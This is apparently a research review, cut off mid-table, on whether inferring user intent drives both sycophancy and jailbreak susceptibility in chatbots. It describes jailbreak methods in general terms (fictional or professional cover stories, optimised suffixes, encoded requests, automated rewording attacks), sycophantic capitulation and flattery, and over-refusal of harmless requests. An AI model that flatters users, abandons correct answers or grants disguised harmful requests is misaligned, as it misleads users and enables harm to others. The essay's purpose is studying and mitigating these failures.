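# Is user-intent modeling the common root of sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility?

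## What the hypothesis says and what would count as evidence

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that predict text, which their developers have trained further to act as assistants. An assistant has to infer what a user wants, because requests rarely make this fully clear. Sycophancy means telling users what they appear to want to hear at the expense of accuracy or frank judgment. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to grant a request it would normally refuse. The common-root hypothesis is that inferring and satisfying what users want, strengthened by training for helpfulness, causes both sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks.

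Sycophancy can be as minor as a chatbot dropping the right answer to a trivia question in favor of the user's wrong guess. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 models about 42,000 factual questions with no user opinion, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect one. Every model did best when the user's opinion was right and worst when it was wrong.

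*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a jailbreak in which a model that refuses a direct request for help building a bomb complies when asked for realistic fiction on the subject. Presenting a dangerous question as part of one's job can have the same effect. In each case, the model responds properly to the question alone but fails when the prompt includes something extra. It is disputed whether the resemblance goes any deeper.

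### How developers train the models

In pretraining, the model learns facts, languages and the patterns of human conversation by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Helpfulness training then rewards responses that people rate as helpful, or that a reward model (a second model that imitates such ratings) scores highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers suspected early on of contributing to sycophancy. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reported sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, across four kinds of writing task, and examined whether human preference judgments were responsible.

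Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but it can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), an account of OpenAI's methods, reports that models were traditionally trained to comply fully or refuse outright depending on the user's apparent intent. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics when the wording gave no hint of a purpose, but refused a slightly blunter version that asked for the same information.

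With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to rewarding the safety of the answer. The new reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is. Intent still matters, because the policy has the model decline when a user openly states an intent to do harm. Developers have therefore asked their models to infer the user's purpose, and anyone who attributes jailbreaks to that inference has to explain why it goes wrong.

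### What researchers can read and change inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which some property varies. The usual way to find one is to subtract averages. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue in the prompt and computed

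d = (μ_flipped − μ_resisted) / ‖μ_flipped − μ_resisted‖

where μ_flipped is the mean activation over the prompts on which the model abandoned a correct answer for the one the cue suggested, and μ_resisted is the mean over those on which it kept the correct answer.

Researchers use directions in two ways. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations, and if it succeeds, the information is present there. Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs, which can test whether the information affects the output.

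It is easy to read too much into a probe score. If a user states their profession in the prompt, recovering it with a probe shows very little. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring each score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict. The informative quantity is (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). Garg reanalysed four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, and found that some of the claims held up while the input text largely explained others.

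The user model is the information inside a language model about who the user is and what the user wants. Inferred intent is the part about the user's purpose, such as seeking reassurance or planning harm. Words like "infer" and "assume" here refer to information that affects the output, and don't imply a mind. The user model can also be wrong about the real person. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the user model by asking the language model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. Two of these matter a good deal for the hypothesis: whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial, and whether the user wants truth, confirmation or persuasion.

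### Which failures are in scope

Agreeing with a user is often right, so a definition of sycophancy has to distinguish it from appropriate agreement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift reduces factual grounding, scrutiny or due correction. By this definition, a model is not sycophantic if it changes its answer because the user produced new evidence, or if it is merely warm.

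Factual sycophancy is giving up a correct answer because the user suggests or insists on a wrong one. Social sycophancy is excessive validation of a user's actions, feelings or framing, where there may be no single correct answer. Some papers add opinion sycophancy, a term *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses for a model that first takes a neutral stance on a strongly held view and then gives way. The common-root hypothesis fits social sycophancy most naturally, because a person who asks whether they behaved badly might want either comfort or a verdict, and the reply depends on which. Factual sycophancy could have a simpler explanation. A wrong answer in the prompt might make the model more likely to give that answer, whoever put it there.

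The only jailbreaks the hypothesis covers are context-based ones, which change the apparent purpose, speaker or setting of a request. *CCFC* (2025) describes such an attack as a prohibited instruction inside a harmless-looking wrapper. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately tried to break a model. Harmless-sounding context was the technique participants most often used on its own, and the only one that featured in a successful attack on each of the nine tasks. Manipulating the wording and escalating by small steps had more successes overall, with 12 each.

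Other jailbreaks append a string of characters that a search algorithm has optimised to stop the model from refusing. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) calls these strings unintelligible and opaque. Such a string makes no evident claim about who the user is, so the hypothesis does not obviously cover it. These attacks also show that refusal can fail without a false context, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a false context works through the user model.

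### Inferring a want and satisfying it

The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that text in the prompt changes the model's representation of the user, including what the user seems to want. The second is that helpfulness training has left the model with a tendency to give whatever response would serve that want. Either process, inferring the want or serving it, can fail while the other works.

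Suppose a user wants a frank verdict on a quarrel and the model treats the question as a plea for comfort. Serving the want would have been fine if the want had been the right one. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, propose this as the source of social sycophancy. They found that people expect objective information from an AI more often than from another person when the question is identical, and they argue that models trained on human conversation miss the difference. (A broader pragmatic account treats both failures as cooperative conversation misapplied.)

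If a user plainly hopes to hear that a false belief is true and the model says it is, the model has inferred the user's wishes correctly, and its mistake is deferring to them. A similar failure may occur in jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers, and suggests that certain jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present. If that is right, a model can register a request as harmful and still grant it, and inferring the user's intent more accurately would not help.

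This makes the hypothesis harder to establish. Context-based jailbreaks seem to work through the model's inference about the user, since some of the help might have been acceptable if the user really had been a novelist or a safety engineer. Much factual sycophancy seems to come from trying to satisfy the user, who has already said what they believe and left little to infer. If the two failures differ in this way, they are at most related. For them to have a common root in the strict sense, the same kind of inference would have to drive the same tendency to satisfy the user in both.

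### Three rival explanations

*Cue sensitivity.* Perhaps irrelevant text of any kind sways models, whether or not it is about the user. Irpan and colleagues take roughly this view, and their consistency training teaches a model to respond as if the cue were absent. A fair amount of evidence supports it. Only one of the seven cue types that Gupta and colleagues studied was a suggestion from the user. The others included distracting facts, worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier reply from the assistant, and these also turned correct answers into wrong ones. Seo and colleagues found that attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 0.16 on average.

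In Seo and colleagues' experiment, results differed by at most 0.02 between prompts where the user begged not to be let down with a wrong answer and prompts where the user said accuracy was unnecessary. This is a bigger problem for the common-root hypothesis, because both are explicit statements of what the user wants, and a model that responds to users' wants should have treated them differently. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that quoting an expert also hints at the user's own beliefs, so third-party claims still carry some information about the user.

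A rival explanation is that sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility come from the same training incentive but work through separate mechanisms. According to the summary of *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, matching the user's beliefs and biases was highly predictive of which response people preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Raters presumably also like a model that does what they ask. Training on such ratings could teach a model to defer to users about facts and, separately, to carry out their requests, without both habits relying on a common user model. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes jailbreaks as manipulating a model's preference for helpfulness, which fits this explanation and the common-root hypothesis equally well.

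Sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility might have separate causes. Sycophancy might come from preference ratings, and jailbreak susceptibility from gaps in refusal training, which may cover blunt requests much better than disguised ones. Sycophancy may not be a single thing either. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as distinct behaviours. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three supposed modes of sycophancy. A classifier reading the output text reached only 57.8% accuracy in telling them apart, but the activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward. These findings don't rule out a common root, since a single user model early in the computation could feed several distinct processes later.

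### Four predictions, and who else makes them

| Prediction of the common-root hypothesis | Cue sensitivity | Shared incentive, separate mechanisms | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training raises both failures | Also predicted, if training makes models heed prompt text more | Also predicted | Only by coincidence |
| The failures vary together across models and prompts | Also predicted | Across models, with no reason to expect it across prompts | Across models, through size or general quality |
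| One internal user representation influences both | Not predicted | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| A remedy for one helps with the other | Also predicted, if the remedy teaches models to ignore cues | Also predicted, if the remedy changes the reward | Only if the remedy makes the model less accommodating all round |

Of the hypothesis's predictions, the one about training is the most likely to follow from a rival hypothesis too. In four of the five model families that Gupta and colleagues examined, the pretrained model flipped on fewer than 5% as many prompts as the fully trained model. Most of the cue types they tested had nothing to do with the user, so post-training seems to raise susceptibility to cues in general. A steeper rise for cues that reveal what the user wants would be better evidence for the hypothesis.

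Jailbreak susceptibility is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with when they are presented with a jailbreak. A pretrained model that never learned to refuse would score high even though the jailbreak had no refusal to overcome. The rate is therefore informative only when compared with the share of the same requests that the model complies with when asked plainly. A fair test would also vary helpfulness training while holding refusal training fixed.

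A correlation between sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility across models is weak evidence. Larger models adopted wrong opinions less often in the experiment by Seo and colleagues, and if larger models also refuse more reliably, the two failures will be correlated even if model size is the only link. A better test is whether, within one model, a context that makes the user look more trustworthy, or more in need of support, shifts both failures. Even then, an effect of intent is hard to distinguish from an effect of wording. With unmatched prompts, a model might be reacting to topic, difficulty or phrasing, so Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same and the apparent intent runs from benign through ambiguous to malicious. Matching helps a good deal but cannot remove the problem, because changing the stated intent also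 changes the wording.

That is why the prediction about a shared representation matters most. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so the model cannot be responding to new text. Holmov and colleagues edited inferred intent in this way and changed how often a model refused the same harmful requests. Their test covered refusal, but the hypothesis also requires that the same edit change sycophancy.

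Even if an edit shifted both failures, researchers would need to compare it with random directions and with edits to unrelated attributes, such as the user's gender. An edit that weakened all kinds of resistance would also shift both failures, but would have nothing to do with the user. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that infinitely many directions can produce equivalent behaviour. Researchers therefore can't prove whether the model uses one representation or two just by finding one direction that shifts both failures, or two that point different ways.

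If one remedy reduces both failures, what that shows depends on how the remedy works. Training a model to ignore stray cues should reduce both if cue sensitivity alone explains them, and changing what raters reward could reduce both through two separate mechanisms. A crude remedy that makes the model stubborn would also appear to work on both, but the model would over-refuse more and reject users' correct corrections, so a study has to measure those side effects too. Evidence for the common root would come from a remedy aimed at the user model itself. If researchers corrected a model's tendency to assume that people want reassurance, and context-based jailbreaks then failed more often without any training on jailbreaks, the result would be hard to explain under the rival hypotheses.

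## Theoretical arguments for and against a common root

The most developed argument for a common root comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. A patient who asks which diet to follow instead of chemotherapy is assuming that a diet can replace chemotherapy. Linguists call an assumption that a speaker takes for granted in this way a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) uses the term "accommodation" for what listeners do when they adjust their own view of the situation to fit a presupposition. Accommodation is usually harmless and saves time. For example, when a colleague says she is late because her car broke down, listeners accept that she owns a car without asking.

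Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. They separate understanding a message from accepting it, and suggest that a listener may work out why a remark is relevant, assuming the speaker is trustworthy, while also checking whether the speaker is. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, use these ideas to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. In their account, listeners accommodate a speaker's assumptions unless vigilance stops them, and models have too little vigilance.

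A context-based jailbreak also gives the model something to take for granted, such as the user being a novelist or a security researcher. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe both jailbreaks and sycophancy as failures of motivational vigilance, or attention to why someone is saying something. If they are right, the two failures have a common root, but it differs slightly from the one hypothesized. The fault would lie in how readily the model accepts what users tell it, and it could occur in a model with no tendency to please them.

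### Assumptions that models let pass

Several benchmarks measure how often models leave a bad assumption unchallenged. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) contains 585 patient questions built around common myths about cancer. A medical system that pools answers from several models playing doctors corrected only 2.2% of the false assumptions. The questions were deliberately hard, so that figure doesn't measure how often real patients meet the problem. SAGE-Eval tests 104 safety facts with questions that touch on them only in passing. In an example from *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a parent wants a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. A good answer has to mention the choking risk, although the parent didn't ask about it.

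*ELEPHANT* (2025) measures social sycophancy, which it defines as excessively preserving the user's face, the self-image they want to maintain in a conversation. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), one of its test sets has 3,777 statements loaded with assumptions, and the score is the share of responses that accept the user's framing. Accepting the framing is close to accommodation. Other parts of the benchmark record whether a response validates the user or avoids being direct, which seems closer to satisfying a want. A high score could therefore come from a lack of vigilance, a tendency to please, or both.

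The assumption is hard for a listener to challenge because it is not at issue, meaning that it isn't the point of the remark. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, a paper in the philosophy of language, describes how linguists test for presuppositions by checking whether a listener who didn't know the assumed fact could reasonably reply "hey, wait a minute". Challenging an assumption therefore means interrupting the conversation and leaving the actual question for later. A model that has learned to answer questions as asked will tend not to do this. Li and colleagues count this failure to challenge as an implicit form of sycophancy if the model proceeds as though a false premise were true.

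Wording also affects what models accept. For *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 questions in German, each of which falsely assumed that a politician had been active at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected the assumption in 84% of its responses, Llama-3-8B in 16% and Mistral-7B in 2%. The best predictor of whether Llama rejected it was whether the assumption appeared in a plain question, with a negation or with "possibly", though the effect was small. All three models are old and two are small, so the rates are out of date. But the models went along with false assumptions even though the questions, such as one about a politician singing karaoke, gave no hint of what the user hoped to hear. This favors the vigilance account over the common-root hypothesis.

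More recent models are also sensitive to phrasing. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* (2026) tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. Earlier work had found that models struggle to acknowledge that a user holds a false belief. This weakness shrank or disappeared with some of the 18 phrasings.

### Who makes the claim, and who sees the answer

A vigilant listener should also care who is speaking. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim for a wrong answer. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from a credible outside source than from the user. They also followed it more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a source backed different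 wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source.

These results count against the common-root hypothesis, at least for factual sycophancy, because the user has a rather weak influence on the model's answers. They also fit poorly with the simplest form of cue sensitivity, since a source's track record shouldn't matter so much if any irrelevant text could sway a model. The user does have some influence, however, because models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

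In another test, Shapira and colleagues told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. They conclude that explanations of factual sycophancy put too much emphasis on the user's approval. But in both conditions they also told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which could have weakened any tendency to please the user. A model might also have learned to defer because deference pleased raters, and then kept deferring even when the user wouldn't see the answer, so the lack of an audience effect doesn't refute the common-root hypothesis.

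The same researchers set to zero 1,000 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that supported factual sycophancy in each of two small open models. Factual sycophancy fell, but the models also accepted corrections from experts, reference works and tools less often. When the researchers chose weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. The two behaviors therefore appear to depend partly on the same weights. The researchers found no consistent evidence that social sycophancy depends on them as well.

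The vigilance account has its own problem, because "too little vigilance" may be one name for several different faults. Psychologists distinguish vigilance about competence (whether the speaker knows) from vigilance about motives (whether the speaker is acting in good faith). A user who insists on a wrong answer is usually sincere but mistaken, so factual sycophancy is a lapse in vigilance about competence, while falling for a jailbreak is a lapse in vigilance about motives. Someone fishing for a compliment may be neither mistaken nor dishonest about what they want, and it isn't clear that more vigilance of either kind would change the reply.

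No one has directly tested the link to jailbreaks either. In simple scenarios, Wu and colleagues varied how close a recommender was to the listener and how much money the recommender stood to make. Language models without step-by-step reasoning followed a rational model of trust fairly well, with correlations above 0.78. On 300 real YouTube sponsorships, the correlation fell below 0.2, but it rose substantially when a prompt drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives. So these models, from 2025 or earlier, had some capacity for vigilance but often failed to apply it. However, the speakers were selling products rather than disguising harmful requests.

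### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The best-known explanations of jailbreaks are older and don't rely on a model of the user. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two. The first is competing objectives: developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The second is mismatched generalization, which occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore be able to fulfill a request in an unusual format that is unlike anything it has learned to refuse.

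Wei and colleagues tried 30 prompting methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' own red-teaming. For every request, at least one attack succeeded on each model. GPT-4 granted 25% of the requests when instructions restricted how it could word its reply, and none when those instructions were reversed, which supported the first explanation, competing objectives. GPT-4 also granted up to 34% of requests when they were encoded, while GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. This supported the second explanation, that safety training does not cover all of a model's abilities. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem, because competing objectives come from what training rewards, and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover.

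A false context might lead a model to favor helpfulness over safety, which is close to the "satisfying" half of the common-root hypothesis, or it might just make a request look unfamiliar. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, but other kinds of attack still worked on it. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play. These results suggest that its training taught it to avoid a format without improving its grasp of what the user wanted.

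*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the two explanations in terms of which domains of language each training stage covers. It classifies a harmful request disguised as an educational question as a case of competing objectives.

OpenAI made a bigger change when it switched from refusal training to rewarding safe output. Yuan and colleagues justify the switch by arguing that refusal becomes brittle when it depends on the intent a prompt implies. They compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. In automated grading, the new model was also safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and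 harmful uses. If a model becomes safer when it relies less on inferred intent, that reliance was probably part of the problem. However, the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so the result is better evidence about ambiguous requests than about deliberate jailbreaks.

Inferring intent can't be the whole problem, because Uppaal and colleagues report that some models fail to recognise that a request calls for limits, while others fail to keep to those limits as they write.

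### Flattery in numbers

A small decision model helps show how inferring what a user wants differs from satisfying the user. The numbers here and in the next part are invented for illustration. Suppose a user shares a mediocre short story and asks what the model thinks. Some users want reassurance and others want an assessment, and the table shows how satisfied each kind of user would be.

| Reply | User wants reassurance | User wants an assessment |
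|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1 | 0.2 |
| Critique | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Let p be the model's estimate of the share of such users who want reassurance. The expected satisfaction is

praise: p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

critique: 0.4p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.5p

A model that maximises satisfaction will praise the story when 1.3p exceeds 0.7, which means when p is above about 0.54.

Suppose the true share is 0.4 but the model's estimate is 0.7. The model praises the story, and average satisfaction is 0.52, when a critique would have raised it to 0.70. Correcting this error in the user model would make the model both more honest and more pleasing. The finding that people expect objective information from an AI more often than from a person suggests that some real flattery comes from this kind of error.

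Now suppose that the true share of users who want reassurance is 0.7. Praise scores 0.76 and critique 0.55, so the model flatters users because it has understood them correctly. To prevent this, the scoring has to reward honesty separately from what the user wants. If being frank adds h to a reply's score, critique scores higher than praise once h exceeds 0.21. An h above 0.6 is enough even for a user who certainly wants reassurance.

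*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) offers a reason to include such a weight. If a chatbot supplies examples chosen to fit a user's theory, a perfectly rational user who takes them for an unbiased sample will become more confident with each one without getting any closer to the truth. The user's satisfaction is a poor guide to their interests here, even though they have made no mistake in reasoning.

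Cognitive scientists have a more elaborate version of this trade-off. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, use a model of polite speech in which a speaker chooses words to maximise

U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pre · U_pre

The three terms stand for informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. The researchers asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI what a speaker would say about, for example, a bad cake, and estimated the weights from the answers. They expected sycophancy to show up as a high weight on appearances, low weights on information and actual kindness, and a wish to come across as kind. This pattern appeared when they instructed the models to make people feel good rather than inform them. Because the instruction asked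 for something close to flattery, the result shows that the measure can detect such behavior, but it is little evidence of where unprompted sycophancy comes from.

The speaker in the polite-speech model never works out what a particular listener wants. The formula assumes that everyone is happier with a higher rating, and *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) notes that a social term of this kind is enough to encourage white lies. This matters for the common-root hypothesis because a chatbot could likewise be sycophantic with hardly any inference about the user, by flattering everyone on the general assumption that people like praise.

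### A risky request in numbers

Suppose next that a user asks for something that could be dangerous. Helping is worth 1 if the user is benign and costs 9 if not, and refusing is worth 0. If q is the model's estimate of the probability that the user is benign, helping has an expected value of

q − 9(1 − q) = 10q − 9

so the model should help only when q is above 0.9. At q = 0.5 the value is −4 and the model refuses. If a false context lifts q to 0.95, the value becomes 0.5 and the model helps. Its priorities haven't changed, and the jailbreak works entirely through the user model.

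The model can also switch from refusing to helping without being deceived. If it gets a bonus b for pleasing the user, benign or not, it helps when 10q − 9 + b is above zero. At q = 0.5, any bonus above 4 is enough to make it help, even if it has estimated the risk correctly.

More often the two would work together. A bonus of 2 lowers the threshold for q from 0.9 to 0.7, so a cover story that lifts q to only 0.75 would now succeed. If real models resemble this one, there may be no clear answer to whether a jailbreak works through inference or through eagerness to help, because each makes up for a shortage of the other.

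By Bayes' rule, a cover story should multiply the odds that the user is benign by how much more often benign users tell it than malicious ones do. For q to rise from 0.5 to 0.95, benign users would have to tell it 19 times as often. Once attackers learn that a story works, they will copy it. If they tell it half as often as benign users, q rises only to 0.67 and the model should refuse. If they tell it equally often, the story carries no information and q stays at 0.5. Inferring intent accurately therefore includes estimating how often people who tell such a story are lying, which is what motivational vigilance means in this example.

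Judging the output also makes q irrelevant for clearly unsafe content if that content earns no reward, as under OpenAI's reward scheme for GPT-5. A false context then has much less influence.

### Why better inference helps with one failure more than the other

A more accurate user model helps against jailbreaks that rely on a false context, because the user is lying about their purpose. It may not reduce sycophancy, because users who want reassurance usually have no reason to hide it, and a better estimate of what they want may only confirm that flattery will please them.

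There is fairly good evidence for the protective half of this asymmetry. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to write down the intent behind a request before answering it. The training data contained 100 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a description of its hidden purpose and a safe reply, and a larger number of harmless requests. The success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request, fell from 88% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 99% to 22% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 98% to 40% for GPT-4.1 mini.

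It is harder to say how much of this came from inferring intent. Extra safety training without the intent step left the rate at 96% or more, but that training also left out the disguised prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the intent step. A cleaner comparison is a method that only prompts the model to analyse the user's intent first, with no new training. It reduced the rates to 32%, 89% and 60% respectively. Attention to intent therefore seems to help, but the benefit depends a lot on whether the model analyses intent well. Yeo and colleagues found that the prompted models often missed the hidden harm. Their own method also refused fewer harmless requests than the other defenses, so the improvement doesn't look like a general increase in caution.

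The other half of the asymmetry, that accurate inference can lead to flattery, rests mainly on the argument, which is plausible. But the worked example shows that the asymmetry comes from the costs included in each calculation rather than from inference. Accurate inference protects against the jailbreak because the calculation includes a cost of 9 for helping a malicious user. If the bonus for pleasing were above 9, the model would help a user it had correctly identified as malicious. The flattery calculation, as first set up, includes no cost for misleading anyone. Once honesty has a weight above 0.6, the model gives a critique whatever the user wants, so accurate inference does no harm and could even help the model phrase the critique kindly.

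Real training may contain the same imbalance. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so harm counts separately in training, whereas preference data can directly reward agreement with the user. If so, the asymmetry reflects how developers currently train models and could disappear with different rewards.

### What is left of the hypothesis

Better inference of user intent should make a model less susceptible to jailbreaks, and could make it more or less sycophantic depending on what users really want. This contradicts the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which modeling the user's intent causes both failures, so a model that did more of it, or did it better, should be worse on both.

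A second version puts the root in the tendency to satisfy. Let b now stand for extra weight on pleasing the user in both examples. The model praises the story when

(1 + b)(1.3p − 0.7) > h

and grants the risky request when

10q − 9 + b > 0

If h = 0.5, p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, and both estimates are accurate, the model gives an honest critique and refuses the request when b = 0, but flatters the user and grants the request when b = 2. Its user model is the same in both cases, so a single change in what it values produces both failures. The asymmetry doesn't affect this version.

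The expression 1.3p − 0.7 is negative when p is below 0.54, so a larger b then makes the model more inclined to criticise. A model that predicts users want a frank assessment will please them by being frank. A larger b still makes it more willing to grant risky requests. Helpfulness training could therefore make a model both less sycophantic and easier to jailbreak, if it also trained the model to predict that people mostly want the truth. Under the second version, the two failures should rise together only where the model predicts that users want agreement or comfort. A study that averages over all kinds of question could miss the connection.

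Factual sycophancy fits this version least well. Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that models mostly treat a user's wrong answer as weak evidence and give it too much weight, much as they do with claims from other sources. The second version better explains social sycophancy and some context-based jailbreaks, but it is close to the rival view that a shared incentive produces separate mechanisms. The equations use one b for both decisions, but a model with two unconnected habits would give the same replies in these examples.

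## Evidence from the stages of training

If satisfying users is the common root, training a model to be helpful should make it both more sycophantic and easier to jailbreak. Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, which let researchers see when a behavior appears.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Some developers end pretraining with mid-training, a shorter run on selected data that can include instructions and replies. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between better and worse replies, either through reinforcement learning with a reward model or more directly through direct preference optimization (DPO). Only preference training rewards a model for replies that people like, so sycophancy that appears earlier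 needs another explanation.

### When sycophancy appears

In most of the models Gupta and colleagues tested, misleading cues flipped far fewer answers in the base version than in the aligned (post-trained) version. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B flipped its answer on 11 prompts, and the aligned version on about 5,950. For Gemma-2-9B, the count rose from 62 to about 5,220. Qwen-2.5-7B was the exception, with 5,580 flips before alignment and about 3,680 after. Its developers had used earlier aligned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. This may explain the exception, but the comparison can't test that.

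Raw counts could exaggerate the difference, because a model can only abandon a correct answer if it could give one in the first place. Gupta and colleagues also measured how often OLMo-2-7B flipped on questions it could answer correctly. The rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the largest change between any two released stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example assistant replies and comes before preference training, so this increase did not require a reward for pleasing people, though the example replies may themselves have been sycophantic.

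Activations also suggest that alignment makes models more responsive to cues in general. Gupta and colleagues trained probes on the base models' activations to predict which prompts would make the aligned versions flip, and compared the probes' scores on the same questions with and without the cue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a user's suggestion raised the score by 0.17, while five other cues raised it by an average of only 0.03. The base models thus already registered a user's suggestion to some extent, but hardly registered the other cues. After alignment, probes could predict flips for all these cues.

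*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) places the origin of sycophancy earlier. The researchers tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training paths, and 504 of those checkpoints came from pretraining. Each test began with a short moral scenario, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, calling the act wrong in one version and acceptable in another. The user then stated an opinion, questioned the verdict without offering a different one, or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

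Their main measure is capitulation, the extra probability of abandoning the first verdict when the user opposes it:

S = ½ Σ_r [flip(r, opposing) − flip(r, neutral)]

Here r is the planted verdict, and flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from r. The neutral remark is an important control because, at the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B switched from the planted verdict with probability 0.46 even when nobody disagreed. A second measure, deference, is how far the answer moves when the user switches sides and the planted verdict is held fixed. It can't exceed 0.5.

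Most of the training paths showed capitulation before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 and deference from 0.21 to 0.43 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first available checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B mostly did not capitulate until supervised fine-tuning, which raised its capitulation from 0.10 to 0.27. From base model to release, the median change in capitulation was 0.11 in either direction.

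These results are hard to reconcile with Gupta and colleagues' finding that most of their base models almost never flipped, but the tests differ. Gupta and colleagues asked about facts the model had got right on its own, while Huang and Cai assigned the model a verdict on a moral question. A base model might keep its own correct factual answer but still follow the user when the judgment was assigned to it. Huang and Cai cite an unpublished study that supports this explanation, in which base models seldom abandoned their own correct answers when challenged, but post-trained models did. They also cite one that counts against it, in which OLMo-2 began to follow suggested answers within a few billion words of pretraining text. The disagreement isn't settled, and differences in how researchers present the prompts may explain part of it.

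### Instruct and thinking models

OLMo-3 comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons before answering. On the moral accounts, post-training lowered the 7B Instruct model's capitulation and raised the Think model's, by roughly 0.15 or less. Huang and Cai also ran the test on 240 factual claims. The table gives capitulation for the base and released models, with the conversation written either as lines labelled "User" and "Assistant" or in the model's own chat format. Tülu-3 is another family of open models, built on Meta's Llama-3.1.

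| Model | Labelled lines, base → released | Chat format, base → released |
|---|---|---|
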